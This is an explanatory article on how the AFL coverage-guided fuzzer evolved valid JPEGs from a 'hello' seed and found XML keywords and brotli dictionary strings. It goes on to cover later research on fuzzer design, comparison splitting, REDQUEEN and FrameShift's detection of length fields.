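# The AFL fuzzer that evolved JPEG images from the word "hello", and what it shows about search

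## How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

In November 2014, the security researcher Michał Zalewski gave his testing tool, american fuzzy lop (AFL), a text file containing the word "hello" and a program that decodes JPEG images. AFL gradually turned the file into valid JPEGs without any description of the format. Zalewski reported this in a blog post, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). People outside software testing cite the episode because it seems to show clearly that a simple search can produce intricate structure that nobody put into it.

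AFL is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program, called the target, on very many altered inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. Zalewski's target was djpeg, a small utility that comes with a widely used JPEG library. Fuzzing matters most for programs like this, which have to read files from strangers. A photo with a nonsensical length field should produce an error message, but if the programmer forgot a check, it may crash the program or let an attacker take it over. A fuzzer looks for such mistakes by brute force. It changes some bytes of a file, runs the target on the result, records any crash, and repeats this millions of times. In *american fuzzy lop*, the tool's official documentation, Zalewski credits fuzzing with finding the vast majority of known bugs that let attackers run their own code or gain privileges in security-critical software. In *Registered Report* (2022), Fioraldi, Mantovani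 and colleagues trace the method to the early 1990s, when fuzzers fed random data to a program and the only feedback was crashes and error conditions.

Blind fuzzing, meaning random alteration with no feedback from the target, rarely gets far into a file parser. A JPEG must open with the bytes 0xff and 0xd8 (255 and 216 in decimal), and djpeg prints an error and quits if it finds anything else. Two random bytes match with a probability of 1 in 65,536. Each further required byte makes a match 256 times less likely, so the probability for three bytes is about 1 in 16.8 million. In *A bit more about american fuzzy lop* (2014), a post on the tool's design, Zalewski wrote that three such bytes can already be an insurmountable obstacle for a typical fuzzer, and an image needs far more than three. Fioraldi and colleagues also point out that when a random change does get past a check, a blind fuzzer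 doesn't register the progress unless the target crashes straight away, so it discards the file.

If the tool could instead detect each correct byte, it could keep that byte and move on to the next. Three bytes would then take at most 768 attempts, 256 for each, because the attempts would add up instead of multiplying (assuming the tool alters the right positions). How much this helps depends on the target program. The tool can detect each correct byte if the program checks them one at a time, with a separate branch for each. An atomic comparison checks several bytes at once and doesn't reveal a partial match, so the odds remain as bad as before.

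Coverage-guided fuzzing uses those signals to keep an altered input for further alteration when it triggers new behaviour in the target's code. AFL popularised the approach but did not originate it. AFL's *ChangeLog* dates the first public release to 12 November 2013. On 7 August 2014, Zalewski (2014), in *(kind of) new tool*, announced AFL on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, and mentioned several image-parsing bugs that the tool had already found.

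AFL's forerunners date from 2007, according to AFL++'s *Historical Notes*. (AFL++ is a successor project by other developers that hosts Zalewski's documentation.) Tavis Ormandy had used coverage measurements to pick good starting files from a large collection. Zalewski's own earlier tool, Bunny, ran an evolutionary loop much like AFL's but also tried to work out how individual input bits related to the target's internal state. This analysis made Bunny brittle. The tool needed adjusting for nearly every new target and did not do much better than cruder tools. Zalewski gave it up, and AFL does not attempt that kind of analysis.

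### The loop

About six weeks after the JPEG run, Zalewski (2014), in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, described the mechanics to AFL's mailing list. His fuller account, AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, is later and covers features that the tool lacked in November 2014. Both describe essentially the same procedure:

1. AFL loads one or more starting files, the seeds, into a queue.
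2. It takes the next file from the queue.
3. It trims the file, deleting blocks of various lengths and checking each time whether the target still behaves in the same way. If so, the shorter version replaces the longer one.
4. It makes an altered copy.
5. It runs the target on the copy and reads off which branches the target took.
6. If the copy triggered anything new, AFL adds it to the end of the queue. If not, AFL throws it away.
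7. After a great many altered copies AFL moves on to the next file, and at the end of the queue it goes back to the beginning.

AFL never stops on its own. The user decides when to end the run.

According to the official documentation, seeds should be good examples of the data the target expects, preferably under 1 kB. "Hello" is small, but it isn't an example of a JPEG. Small seeds are better because large files slow the target down, and a random change to a large file will more often land in bulk data than in a byte that controls the file's structure. Trimming also keeps files small, although it may not have played a part in the JPEG run. AFL introduced trimming in version 0.45b, according to its changelog, but on 25 October, less than two weeks before Zalewski's post, Wilk (2014) listed the version as 0.40b in *Bug#766760*, a proposal to package AFL for the Debian operating system.

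The loop is only useful if each run takes very little time, so AFL uses a fork server, a design by Jann Horn. The target starts up once and pauses, and the operating system then quickly copies it for every run. On fast targets, this typically makes fuzzing 1.5 to 2 times as quick. The fork server was added in version 0.36b, so it was in place for the JPEG run.

### What counts as new

AFL learns which branches the target took through instrumentation: small pieces of code added to the target at compile time, when a compiler turns the programmer's source code into something the machine can run. They sit at the start of every function and at the points where the program can go one way or another, and so divide the program into blocks. In the whitepaper's version, each piece amounts to three lines, which come to this in plainer notation:

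```
current = a random number, fixed when the target was compiled
add 1 to map[current XOR previous]
previous = current, moved one binary digit to the right
```

The number `current` identifies the running block, and `previous` derives from the number of the block that ran just before it. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The XOR of `current` and `previous` is a position in `map`, a 64 kB region of memory that both the target and the fuzzer can read. The code adds 1 to the byte at that position, so each of the map's 65,536 bytes counts how often the target jumped from one particular block to another. Such a jump is called an edge, and the edges that an input triggers are its edge coverage.

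The last line shifts the stored number one binary digit to the right, which preserves the direction of the jump. For example, if block A is 1100 and block B is 1010, then without the shift, jumps from A to B and from B to A both land on position 0110 (1010 XOR 1100). With the shift, A is stored as 0110 and B as 0101, so the jump from A to B lands on 1100 and the jump from B to A on 1001. The shift also keeps tight loops distinct, because without it every block that jumps back to itself would land on position zero.

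In November 2014 the instrumentation was cruder than this. The code that Zalewski posted in December has no shift; its last line copies the current location. The map was probably smaller too, since the 64 kB size arrived with version 0.78b, which Fedora (2014), another distributor of Linux software, lists in an update submitted on 2 December. Both differences made AFL overlook some new edges. Even the later version overlooks a few, because two edges can be assigned the same position in the map by chance. According to the AFL++ whitepaper, 1.5% of edges collide in a target with 2,000 branches, 7% in one with 10,000 and 30% in one with 50,000, and most intended targets have between 2,000 and 10,000 branches.

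Edges carry more information than a list of visited blocks. If one input takes the target through blocks A, B, C, D, E and another takes it through A, B, D, C, E, both visit the same blocks, but only the second follows the edges BD, DC and CE.

AFL compares each run with a cumulative record of all the edges seen so far. Suppose the target has taken only the route ABCDE, so the record holds the edges AB, BC, CD and DE. If an altered file then sends the target along ABCAE, AFL keeps the file because the edges CA and AE are new. The next file produces the much longer route ABCABCABCDE. The target has never taken this route before, but its edges AB, BC, CA, CD and DE are all on record by now, and the whitepaper uses it as an example of a route that does not count as new. AFL does not compare whole routes because a program with loops can take a practically unlimited number of them, and the queue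 would fill up with trivial variants.

That example considers only which edges occurred, but AFL also looks at how often each one did. It sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A count that falls into a bucket not yet seen for that edge also makes the input new. AFL would therefore keep an input that runs a block twice where it used to run once, but not one that only takes a loop from 47 iterations to 48. It would keep the file with the long route after all, because AB occurs three times in it and had only ever occurred once. The queue typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files, of which only 10–30% are there because of a new edge and the rest because of a changed count.

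### How AFL alters a file

AFL starts on each file by making a fixed series of small changes, position by position from one end to the other. In *Binary fuzzing strategies* (2014), written three months before the JPEG run, Zalewski reported how many new execution paths each kind of change uncovered across a range of file formats, counting only paths that earlier kinds had missed.

| Alteration | What AFL does | New paths per million runs |
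|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | Inverts one bit, then two in a row, then four in a row | About 70, then 20 more, then 10 more |
| Byte flips | Inverts one, two or four whole bytes | About 30 |
| Small additions | Adds or subtracts numbers up to 35 | From about 2 (JPEG) to 8 (the xz archive format) |
| "Interesting" integers | Overwrites data with some two dozen values that often upset programs, such as −1, 256 and 1024 | 2 to 5 |

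These yields are low, well under one success in ten thousand runs. By coincidence, the list of values also spared the fuzzer some searching, because it includes −1, which is 0xff when stored in a single byte, and every JPEG file starts with that byte. Zalewski had picked the values because such numbers cause trouble in ordinary code.

After the fixed steps, AFL makes random changes in a stage called "havoc". It applies between 1 and 64 changes to the same copy before running the target. Some come from the table above. Others set a byte to a random value, or delete, duplicate or overwrite whole blocks of data. Havoc usually uncovers at least as many paths as all the fixed steps together. A run that starts from "hello" needs havoc because the fixed steps cannot make a file longer, and a six-byte text file has to grow a great deal before it can hold an image.

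As a last resort, AFL splices two files from the queue that differ in at least two places. It joins the front of one to the back of the other at a random point, then puts the result through a short round of havoc. Splicing finds about 20% more paths, which the other methods would be unlikely to reach, and lets AFL combine discoveries from separate lines of descent.

None of these alterations uses a description of the file format. The whitepaper calls them "nominally blind", because the search is guided only by the choice of which files to keep. Later versions can also accept a dictionary of words and markers typical of a format, and there is now one for JPEG. It cannot have helped in November 2014, because Zalewski announced the feature for resuming a run in place to the mailing list on 19 December, and the changelog lists dictionaries two releases after that feature.

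### Keeping what is new

When AFL adds a file to the queue, it keeps the file's parent there too. Many search methods instead score each candidate, keep the highest scorers and drop the rest. Jared DeMott's early coverage-guided fuzzer, which he presented in 2007, did roughly this. It tried to find the single input file with the greatest coverage.

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same file. Suppose a parent triggers 400 edges and an altered copy triggers only 90, including one that no earlier input had reached. A search for maximum coverage would discard the copy, but AFL keeps it. If another copy triggers 450 edges, all already recorded from other files, it has the highest coverage so far, but AFL discards it unless one of its counts has moved into a new bucket.

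Fioraldi and colleagues call AFL's rule novelty search, meaning search that keeps whatever behaves differently from what came before, instead of whatever scores best on a goal. It suits file formats because their features often exclude one another. For example, a JPEG encoder can store an image progressively, so that a rough version appears first and sharpens as more data arrives, or in a single pass from top to bottom. A decoder has separate code for each method, and no single image will exercise all of it. A search for one best file would end up with only one branch of the format, whereas a growing queue can hold examples of both and AFL can go on altering each of them. The rule also preserves files that are useless on their own. If the first byte of "hello" is changed to 0xff, the result is still not an image and djpeg still rejects it, but djpeg runs slightly different code in doing so.

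AFL uses scores only to decide which files to work on first and how often. It periodically selects a small set of favoured files that together cover every edge seen so far, preferring short files that run quickly. While any favoured files are still waiting their turn, AFL skips the others 99% of the time. Before version 0.90b, and so probably during the JPEG run, it chose favoured files mainly by their coverage, which is closer to a conventional score. Skipped files stay in the queue, so AFL can still return to them.

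## The run from "hello" to a JPEG, and what happened with other formats

For the JPEG run, Zalewski gave AFL only a folder holding the "hello" file, a folder for the results and the name of the target program, djpeg. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* he printed the names of six files from the resulting queue, along with djpeg's response to each. AFL includes in each file's name its number, its parent or parents and the alteration that produced it, so the names show roughly how the files descended from one another.

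| File | Parent | Alteration | djpeg's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the seed) | None | "Not a JPEG file: starts with 0x68 0x65" |
| 1 | 0 | First byte set to −1 | "Not a JPEG file: starts with 0xff 0x65" |
| 4 | 1 | 16 havoc changes | "JPEG datastream contains no image" |
| 8 | 4 | 2 havoc changes | "Invalid JPEG file structure: two SOI markers" |
| 1005 | 262 and 979 | Splice, then 2 havoc changes | "Quantization table 0x0e was not defined" |
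| 1282 | 1005 and 1270 | Splice, then 2 havoc changes | An image |

### From the first byte to the first image

The bytes 0x68 and 0x65 are the letters "h" and "e". Almost at once, AFL replaced the "h" with 0xff, the −1 from its list of interesting integers. Its other fixed steps would not have produced 0xff, because flipping every bit of "h" gives 0x97, and adding 35, the largest number AFL tries, gives 0x8b. djpeg rejected the new file too, but AFL kept it because it reached a new edge. The second byte, 0xd8, is not on the list, and AFL reached it through a burst of random changes.

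A JPEG consists of segments, most of which start with a two-byte marker, 0xff followed by a byte for the segment's type. The pair 0xff 0xd8 is the start-of-image marker, or SOI. File 4 had this marker, so djpeg accepted it as a JPEG but reached its end without finding a picture.

File 8 contains the SOI marker twice, which is an error because an image can start only once. The decoder has a separate branch for that error, so AFL kept the file. It proved useful because changing one byte of the second SOI marker turns it into the marker for another kind of segment.

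The decoder may also have made the search easier by skipping stray bytes. The open-source operating system ReactOS includes a later revision of the library's marker-reading code, *jdmarker.c*. After the SOI marker, this code skips any bytes before the next 0xff, although according to a comment in the code such bytes never occur in a valid file. If the version in Zalewski's run did the same, leftover letters from "hello" did no harm, and AFL did not have to put the next marker in an exact position.

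Zalewski printed none of the next thousand or so files. Over that stretch AFL came up with the main segments that a decoder needs:

- The start of frame (SOF) gives the image's height, width and number of colour components, and assigns a quantization table to each component.
- A quantization table lists 64 step sizes. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 numbers and rounds them, some more coarsely than others, and the table sets how coarsely.
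- A Huffman table assigns a string of bits to each value in the compressed data. Frequent values get short strings.
- The start of scan (SOS) lists the components and Huffman tables for the compressed data that comes right after it.

The frame header (SOF segment) in file 1005 assigned quantization table 0x0e (14 in decimal) to a component, but the file had no such table. The code that reads the header stores this number without checking it. The library looks for the table only when it is about to decode a scan, so file 1005 must already have had frame and scan headers that djpeg accepted.

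The name of file 1005 also lacks the tag "+cov", which AFL adds when a file reaches a new edge. AFL must therefore have kept the file because some edge occurred a different number of times than before. A version of AFL that ignored counts would have thrown away file 1005, which became one of the two parents of the first image, though it might have found an image by another route.

The first image came after about six hours on an eight-core machine. It was blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. The decoder requires only that both dimensions be greater than zero, so nothing pushed AFL toward a more ordinary shape. The 7,069 bytes recorded in the log are the size of djpeg's decoded output, not the JPEG. The 3 × 784 pixels take three bytes each, or 7,056 bytes in total, and the output format's header adds 13.

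Zalewski estimated that the process took several hundred generations and several hundred million runs of djpeg. If there were 300 million runs, AFL ran djpeg about 14,000 times a second and kept roughly one in every 234,000 files it tried.

Once AFL had an image, it used it as a parent like any other file in the queue and quickly produced a wide variety of more interesting pictures. Zalewski valued this variety more than the first image. A tester normally has to collect sample files for every rarely used feature of a format, such as progressive or black-and-white JPEGs, but AFL can discover such features by itself. He later published *afl-generated, minimized image test sets (partial)*, which includes two JPEG collections made with different versions of djpeg. AFL's JPEGs are "valid" only in the sense that a decoder accepts them, and Gutmann (2016) noted in an article on fuzzing that they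 did not necessarily show, for example, the Eiffel Tower.

All of this comes from one run. Zalewski did not report repeating it with different random choices, so it's unclear from his post whether six hours was typical or lucky. He also didn't run a blind fuzzer on djpeg for comparison, and argued only that one would have essentially no chance of succeeding. The run shows that AFL can get from a text file to a decodable image, but not how reliably it does so or which of its features were necessary.

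### Why one byte at a time was enough

The earlier calculation for three bytes extends to any number of bytes, k. Guessing them takes at most 256 × k tries if the target signals each correct byte, and up to 256^k if it checks them all together, so the gap grows very quickly as k increases.

| Bytes to match | Tries, one byte at a time | Tries, all at once | Time for all at once, at 14,000 runs a second |
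|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 65,536 | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 1,024 | About 4.3 billion | 3.6 days |
| 9 | 2,304 | About 4.7 × 10^21 | 11 billion years |
| 14 | 3,584 | About 5.2 × 10^33 | 10^22 years |

These figures are for a tool that alters only the bytes in question and never tries the same value twice. AFL spends many runs on other positions and on repeats, so it needs more runs than either column shows.

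At first sight, the library's source code seems to check the two bytes of the JPEG header together. The function that looks for the SOI marker reads both bytes and then tests them in a single statement, which comes to this:

```
if (first byte is not 0xff OR second byte is not 0xd8) stop with an error
```

In C, though, a program evaluates the right side of such an "or" only if the left side is false, so if the first byte is wrong, it doesn't check the second. A compiler normally turns this into two comparisons, each with its own jump, and AFL's instrumentation can tell them apart. ReactOS has a 2025 revision and Zalewski used version 9a, but his log shows that the comparisons were separate in his copy too. Files 0 and 1 differ only in their first byte, and AFL tagged file 1 as reaching a new edge.

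The next stage suits AFL just as well. After finding a marker, the decoder uses one byte, the segment's type, to choose what to do, and most types have their own code. AFL had to guess only that byte to reach the code for Huffman tables or the start of a frame, and almost any type it hit at that stage would be new.

The decoder's error handling also helps. Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, hosts a copy of the JPEG library's list of error messages, which has separate entries for a second SOF marker, a missing SOS marker, an undefined Huffman table and an undefined quantization table. AFL doesn't read these messages, but the decoder has to branch to produce them, so distinguishing many kinds of broken file lets the search progress in many small steps.

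Some checks in the decoder test two bytes at once. The SOF segment begins with a two-byte length, which must equal 8 plus 3 for each colour component. For three components that is 17, or the bytes 0x00 and 0x11. The program combines the two bytes into one number before comparing it, which makes the comparison atomic, and the SOS segment has a similar check. AFL could get past both by brute force because two bytes have only 65,536 combinations. It needed feedback often enough to keep each remaining guess small, and the JPEG decoder happened to provide it.

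### The limit Zalewski expected

In the same post, Zalewski gave an example of a check that would stop AFL. A program might compare part of a file's header with the 14-character string "h4ck3d by p1gZ" and quit unless the whole string matches. The standard function `strcmp` does the comparison and returns only whether the strings are the same or which would come first alphabetically, so AFL would have to guess all 14 characters at once.

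For this reason he did not expect AFL to have much luck producing PNG images or non-trivial HTML pages from scratch, and thought it would need a better starting file than "hello". A PNG file starts with an eight-byte signature and has a four-byte checksum after every block, which becomes wrong if any byte of the block changes. HTML is full of long keywords. Zalewski's later image collections include PNGs made by AFL, but he did not state what file that run started from, so they don't count against his prediction.

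He wrote that to handle such checks consistently, a fuzzer would have to understand how the target works on a completely different level, and he thought practical tools for this were probably years away. The AFL++ whitepaper describes a partial remedy that AFL later gained. If changing any byte in a run of neighbouring bytes has the same effect on the path the target takes through its code, AFL treats the run as a keyword that the target compares all at once, and saves it for reuse. This works only for keywords already in the file.

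### ELF files and the CDATA opening

The JPEG post also lists other formats that AFL had produced this way. AFL wrote valid scripts when its target was the command interpreter bash, and made GIFs when it was the library giflib. When it targeted tools that identify file types, it made files that the tools recognised as Atari programs, boot sectors and ELF files, the standard format for programs on Linux. Zalewski gave no logs or running times for these, so they show that the method worked on several targets but little about how hard each format was to produce.

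Zalewski returned to the ELF files later that month in *afl-fuzz* (2014), a post about an unexpected result with XML. An ELF file starts with a four-byte signature, which AFL had found easily when testing the programs `file` and `objdump`. He later learned that researchers often used this task as a benchmark for much more elaborate tools, including some based on symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead down a chosen branch. He did not think his result proved much, since AFL can run a fast target billions of times a day and may have guessed the four bytes. There are only about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so the result could have come from either a byte-by-byte search or luck.

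With XML, AFL produced syntax that luck can't explain. Zalewski gave it a 14-character XML document, `<a b="c">d</a>`, and used xmllint, a utility from the XML library libxml2, as the target. After two days on one machine, file 4641 in the output contained a CDATA section, a stretch of XML in which characters such as "<" count as ordinary text. The section must open with the nine characters `<![CDATA[`. The seed already contained the "<", but trying every combination of the other eight characters would take about five million years, even at ten billion runs a day.

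Zalewski offered two explanations, both based on single-byte branches. One is that AFL had recently begun turning on aggressive compiler optimisation, which may replace a call to `strcmp` with a series of single-character comparisons. For the string "foo", the result is four tests in a row, one for each letter and one for the zero byte that marks the end. Each test has its own jump, so a comparison that looks atomic in the source code runs as several separate steps.

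The other explanation, which Ben Hawkes spotted, is that libxml2's programmers had already written many of their comparisons this way. Zalewski presumed they did it for speed, so that a compiler could avoid examining the same characters again for every keyword.

The intermediate files in AFL's queue fit both accounts. They contained, in order, `<![`, `<![C`, `<![CD`, `<![CDA` and `<![CDAT`, each followed by junk. Of all Zalewski's demonstrations, this is the clearest record of AFL finding a long string one character at a time.

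The source code favours Hawkes's explanation. Android's copy of libxml2 tests for the CDATA opening with CMP9, a shorthand for nine single-character comparisons joined by "and". A program evaluates these from left to right and stops at the first mismatch, just as djpeg does with the two header bytes. AFL could therefore have found the CDATA opening even if the compiler had left every `strcmp` call unchanged.

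The same shorthand explains some of the other fragments Zalewski picked out of the run. They included `<!DOCTY` (most of the nine-character keyword `<!DOCTYPE`) and XML declarations with the words "version" and "standalone". libxml2 uses the shorthand to test for all three words. One declaration gave the XML version as 2.666… with more than twenty decimal places. The library reads version numbers in a loop that accepts any number of digits, and AFL keeps inputs that run a loop more times than before.

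Zalewski called the result "a bit spooky" because AFL had got around a limitation that he had deliberately accepted in its design. A truly atomic comparison would still have stopped AFL, but he had misjudged how many comparisons remain atomic after compilation. Whether AFL can find a keyword depends on the compiled program, so it may be able to produce a given file format when fuzzing one library but not another.

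He had already considered using this by replacing functions such as `strcmp` with slower versions that AFL could instrument. He shipped a small demonstration with the tool but never made it part of AFL itself. (A developer known as laf-intel later did something similar in the compiler, and AFL++'s *README.laf-intel.md* explains how to turn it on.) He also advised readers to treat the CDATA find as a novelty, because AFL would still miss similar syntax in many other programs, and even where it could succeed, a simple generator with the syntax built in would waste far less computing time.

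### Words from a compression library

Zalewski tried AFL on brotli, a compression library used in the Chrome browser, and described the outcome in *AFL experiments, or please eat your brötli* (2017). Testers usually feed a library like this damaged compressed files to look for faults in the decompressor. Others had already done that extensively with brotli, so he tested the compressor. Because a compressor accepts any data, AFL didn't have to produce a valid header or get past errors, and it was guided only by whether an input made the compressor behave in a new way.

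AFL started from a seed file containing just "0". The only serious problem it found was a handful of inputs that brotli took very long to compress, but AFL's queue filled up with odd text. This included pieces of HTML such as `</TD>` and `<META HTTP-`, fragments of web addresses with ".com/" in them, and strings of English words such as "them with themselves" and "where there the".

Zalewski attributed this to brotli's fixed dictionary of strings, which its developers compiled by analysing common web content. When the input contains one of these strings, the compressor can store a short reference to the dictionary instead. Matching a dictionary entry changes what the program does, and AFL detected the change. Zalewski did not trace how AFL got from "0" to a whole word, and wrote only that it "somehow" reconstructed the entries bit by bit.

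He chose these examples from a large collection, and some of them mean little. One was a long row of closing brackets, which he jokingly listed as code in the programming language Lisp. Number-like strings such as "0,000" need little more than copies of the seed. Long words and HTML tags are much harder to explain by chance or by his selection, and the dictionary is an obvious source for them.

The structure is also easiest to trace in brotli's case, because the English and HTML were already in brotli's dictionary as text. AFL recovered pieces of them and strung them together, but it didn't produce any grammar, which the dictionary doesn't contain either. A JPEG decoder, by contrast, contains no JPEG image, only code that reacts differently to different bytes, and AFL had to assemble a file that satisfied all of the decoder's checks.

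## Controlled comparisons of what made the search work

Zalewski compared AFL with a blind fuzzer on a different program, GNU patch, and reported the results in a whitepaper that AFL++ hosts. Patch reads a diff, a list of the differences between two versions of a text file, and applies the changes. Diffs come in several formats, each with its own syntax, so a fuzzer that starts without a diff faces much the same problem as AFL did with djpeg.

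### Blind fuzzing against three kinds of feedback

Zalewski started each run from a dummy text file and varied the feedback the fuzzer used to decide which altered files to keep. In the table, RCS diffs and context diffs are two of the formats, and a chunk is one group of changes.

| Feedback | Edges reached | File with the highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only | 163 | None |
| Blind, one round | 205 | First 2 bytes of an RCS diff |
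| Blind, about as many runs as the guided fuzzers | 265 | First 4 bytes of a context diff |
| New blocks | 1,130 | Almost valid RCS diff |
| New edges | 2,070 | Context diff with one chunk |
| New edges and hit counts (AFL) | 2,597 | Context diff with four chunks |

The longer blind run is the fairer control because it shows that the guided fuzzers didn't do better just by running the target more often. With the extra time, the blind fuzzer went from two correct bytes to four. Beyond the 163 edges of the starting file, it found 102 and AFL found 2,434, about 24 times as many.

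Adding any feedback produced the largest proportional gain. Fuzzing guided by new blocks, the crudest kind of feedback, added more than nine times as many edges as blind fuzzing. Tracking edges instead of blocks nearly doubled the number of edges added, and including hit counts (how often each edge occurs) raised it by another 28%.

In a second experiment, Zalewski removed the random stages and left only fixed steps such as bit flips. These can't change a file's length, so he started from a valid diff, which already reached 717 edges. Blind fuzzing raised the total to 1,409 edges, fuzzing guided by block coverage reached 1,649, fuzzing guided by edge coverage reached 1,734, and AFL's full method reached 2,040. Only the full method found a crash. The ranking was the same as in the first experiment, but AFL now added only 1.9 times as many edges as blind fuzzing. A valid file gets past the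 target's format checks, so even blind changes to it can reach new code. That probably explains much of the narrower gap, but Zalewski changed both the seed and the alterations, so his figures don't separate the two effects.

He also wrote, without giving figures, that the older approach of evolving a single best file seemed to have no substantial benefit over blind fuzzing in these tests. If so, feedback is of little use to a fuzzer that doesn't also keep a varied collection of files.

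These results come from Zalewski's tests of his own tool on one target. He reported no repeat runs, so it's unclear how much luck affected the figures.

### AFL's design choices, tested one at a time

Fioraldi and colleagues tested AFL's design on many more programs. They planned nine experiments, each replacing one feature of AFL with one or more alternatives, and included the first two in their registered report. *Dissecting american fuzzy lop* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022) covers all nine, and Fioraldi's doctoral thesis, *Fuzzing in the 2020s* (2023), gives the scores.

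The team used FuzzBench, a Google service that runs competing fuzzers on the same programs. Their main benchmark had 25 targets with known bugs. Each version of AFL ran on each target in 20 trials of 23 hours, and the team took the median number of bugs found. A version's score on a target is its median as a percentage of the best version's median, and its overall score is the average across targets. The scores are therefore comparable only within an experiment, which is why AFL's score changes from row to row.

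| What AFL does | AFL's score | Alternative | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps files that do something new | 83.3 | Keeps only files that raise a fitness score | 70.2 |
| Uses hit counts | 74.4 | Uses edges alone | 88.1 |
| Works mostly on favoured files | 87.0 | Has no favoured files | 81.9 |
| Prefers short, fast files as favourites | 87.0 | Ignores length and speed | 90.1 |
| Gives promising files more runs | 90.5 | Picks the number of runs at random | 93.5 |
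| Takes the oldest file first | 82.9 | Takes the newest first | 90.3 |
| Splices files as a last resort | 94.7 | Splices as one of its ordinary random changes | 97.2 |
| Trims files | 88.8 | Doesn't trim | 99.3 |
| Stops slow runs at a set limit | 94.7 | Doubles the limit | 97.4 |
| Lets edges share a position in the map | 89.4 | Largely avoids sharing | 96.5 |

AFL's original design did best in only one of the nine experiments, the one on novelty. In each of the other eight, at least one alternative found more bugs on average, and some of the best alternatives were simpler than what they replaced. Fioraldi cautions that most of the results were not statistically significant and that many depended on the target, so the small differences mean little.

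For the novelty experiment, the team took a fitness score from an earlier fuzzer, VUzzer. This score is the number of different blocks an input reaches, multiplied by a sum that grows with how often each block runs. A third version of AFL used both novelty and fitness and scored 83.1, so adding fitness did not improve on novelty alone.

Fitness alone still did best on 4 of the 25 targets. On one PHP target, it reached almost no code beyond what the starting files covered, yet it was the only version to find bugs there. Fioraldi suggests that the bugs may have been in code the starting files already reached, while the other versions spent their time exploring elsewhere. This advantage wouldn't have helped in the JPEG run, because "hello" reached almost none of the decoder and AFL had to reach new code before it could produce an image.

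However, keeping more files doesn't guarantee variety. On grok, an image decoder, AFL found six bugs with its favoured files but only two without them, when it got stuck on files that were too similar.

The result for hit counts conflicts with Zalewski's table, where they raised the number of edges reached by 25%. This is partly because the two studies measured different things. Fioraldi's main benchmark counts bugs, but on another 22 targets, scored by coverage, using hit counts gave the higher score, 99.6 against 98.0. The bug results are also closer than the averages suggest. AFL found more bugs with hit counts on six targets, though the difference was statistically significant on only two, and more without them on five, where it was significant on four.

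Fioraldi suggests that tracking hit counts can fill the queue with near-duplicates, because each edge can then count as new up to eight times. Hit counts may therefore have slowed the JPEG run overall, even though AFL saved file 1005, a parent of the first image, because a hit count changed.

The study fits the JPEG run better on splicing, which produced both the first image and file 1005. In the study, increasing the rate of splicing helped most with parsers of highly structured input, such as PHP's.

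### Getting past atomic comparisons

None of these changes helps much with an atomic comparison such as Zalewski's 14-character string. *AFL++*, by Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, describes two techniques that do.

The laf-intel technique changes the target program during compilation, replacing each comparison of a 16-, 32- or 64-bit number with a chain of single-byte comparisons. It does the same with calls to functions like `strcmp` if one of the strings is known at compile time. AFL's ordinary loop can then find the value one byte at a time.

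REDQUEEN, a separate fuzzer, takes the expected value from the running program. Suppose a file contains `qzvw` where a PNG decoder expects `IHDR`, the name of the first block. REDQUEEN records both sides of the comparison, finds `qzvw` in the file and overwrites it with `IHDR`, so it doesn't have to guess any letters. To avoid overwriting the wrong place, it first replaces as much of the file as it can with random bytes without changing the coverage, which makes any recorded value unlikely to occur twice. REDQUEEN can also temporarily disable a checksum test and repair the checksum later, which removes another obstacle that Zalewski saw in PNG.

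AFL++ has its own version of this technique, which uses instrumentation called CmpLog to record the compared values in memory shared with the fuzzer. The technique relies on the compared value appearing directly in the file, so it can't help if the program has transformed the data beyond recognition before comparing it.

The effect can be very large. On libpcap, a library that reads recorded network traffic, Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues found that only the configurations with REDQUEEN's technique got far into the code. For *FrameShift* (2025), Green, Le Goues and Brown later ran AFL and AFL++ on the same library for 48 hours without a sample file. AFL reached 36 edges on average, and AFL++, with CmpLog and dictionaries, reached 2,835. On the XML library libxml2, REDQUEEN's technique made almost no difference, perhaps because libxml2 already compares many keywords one character at a time.

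Neither technique needs a description of the format, because the expected strings and numbers are in the target program. Both techniques make them easier to find than AFL's coverage map alone does.

### Learning which numbers are lengths

Comparison splitting and copying work when part of the file has to match a value in the program, but a length field has to match another part of the file. In *Frameshift resilient fuzzing*, Green gives the example of a PNG block with four bytes of data. If a fuzzer changes the block's length to 5 without adding a byte, the decoder starts the next block one byte too late. It then reads that block's length as 371 and its type as `RGB` and a zero byte instead of `sRGB`. Random insertions and deletions cause the same kind of damage, so a fuzzer has great difficulty turning one valid file into another of a different size.

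FrameShift, a method by Green and colleagues, finds length fields by experiment. Green took the idea from work on a virus by Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and others in 1961. They found that inserting one unit of DNA usually disabled a gene, but that deleting another nearby often restored it. FrameShift does something similar to each new file in the queue:

1. It looks for groups of 1, 2, 4 or 8 bytes that could be a length, meaning that they form a number no larger than the file's size.
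2. It increases that number, by 255 for groups of two or more bytes and by up to 32 for a single byte, and runs the target. If the file loses more than 5% of its coverage, the number is a suspect.
3. It inserts the same number of bytes at a few likely places, such as the end of the data that the length would describe. If at least 20% of the lost coverage returns, FrameShift records the number as a length field, together with the stretch of data it measures.
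4. It uses the fields it has found to look for others, because some come to light only when the fuzzer keeps those correct.
5. When the fuzzer later inserts or deletes bytes in a measured stretch, FrameShift corrects the length.

The third step separates lengths from other sensitive bytes. Damaging a checksum or a block's type also reduces coverage, but adding bytes elsewhere rarely restores that coverage. FrameShift treats offsets the same way. An offset records where in the file some data begins.

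In one PNG file, FrameShift found nine length fields in 313 milliseconds, using 4,705 runs of the library libpng. It missed the length of the first block, which can't be resized because libpng rejects any length except 13. It also missed the length of a colour block called cHRM, for which libpng requires a fixed size. When Green and colleagues tried the same file on a decoder written in Rust that doesn't require a fixed size for cHRM, FrameShift did identify that length. The fields it finds therefore depend on what the decoder accepts, which differs slightly between PNG decoders.

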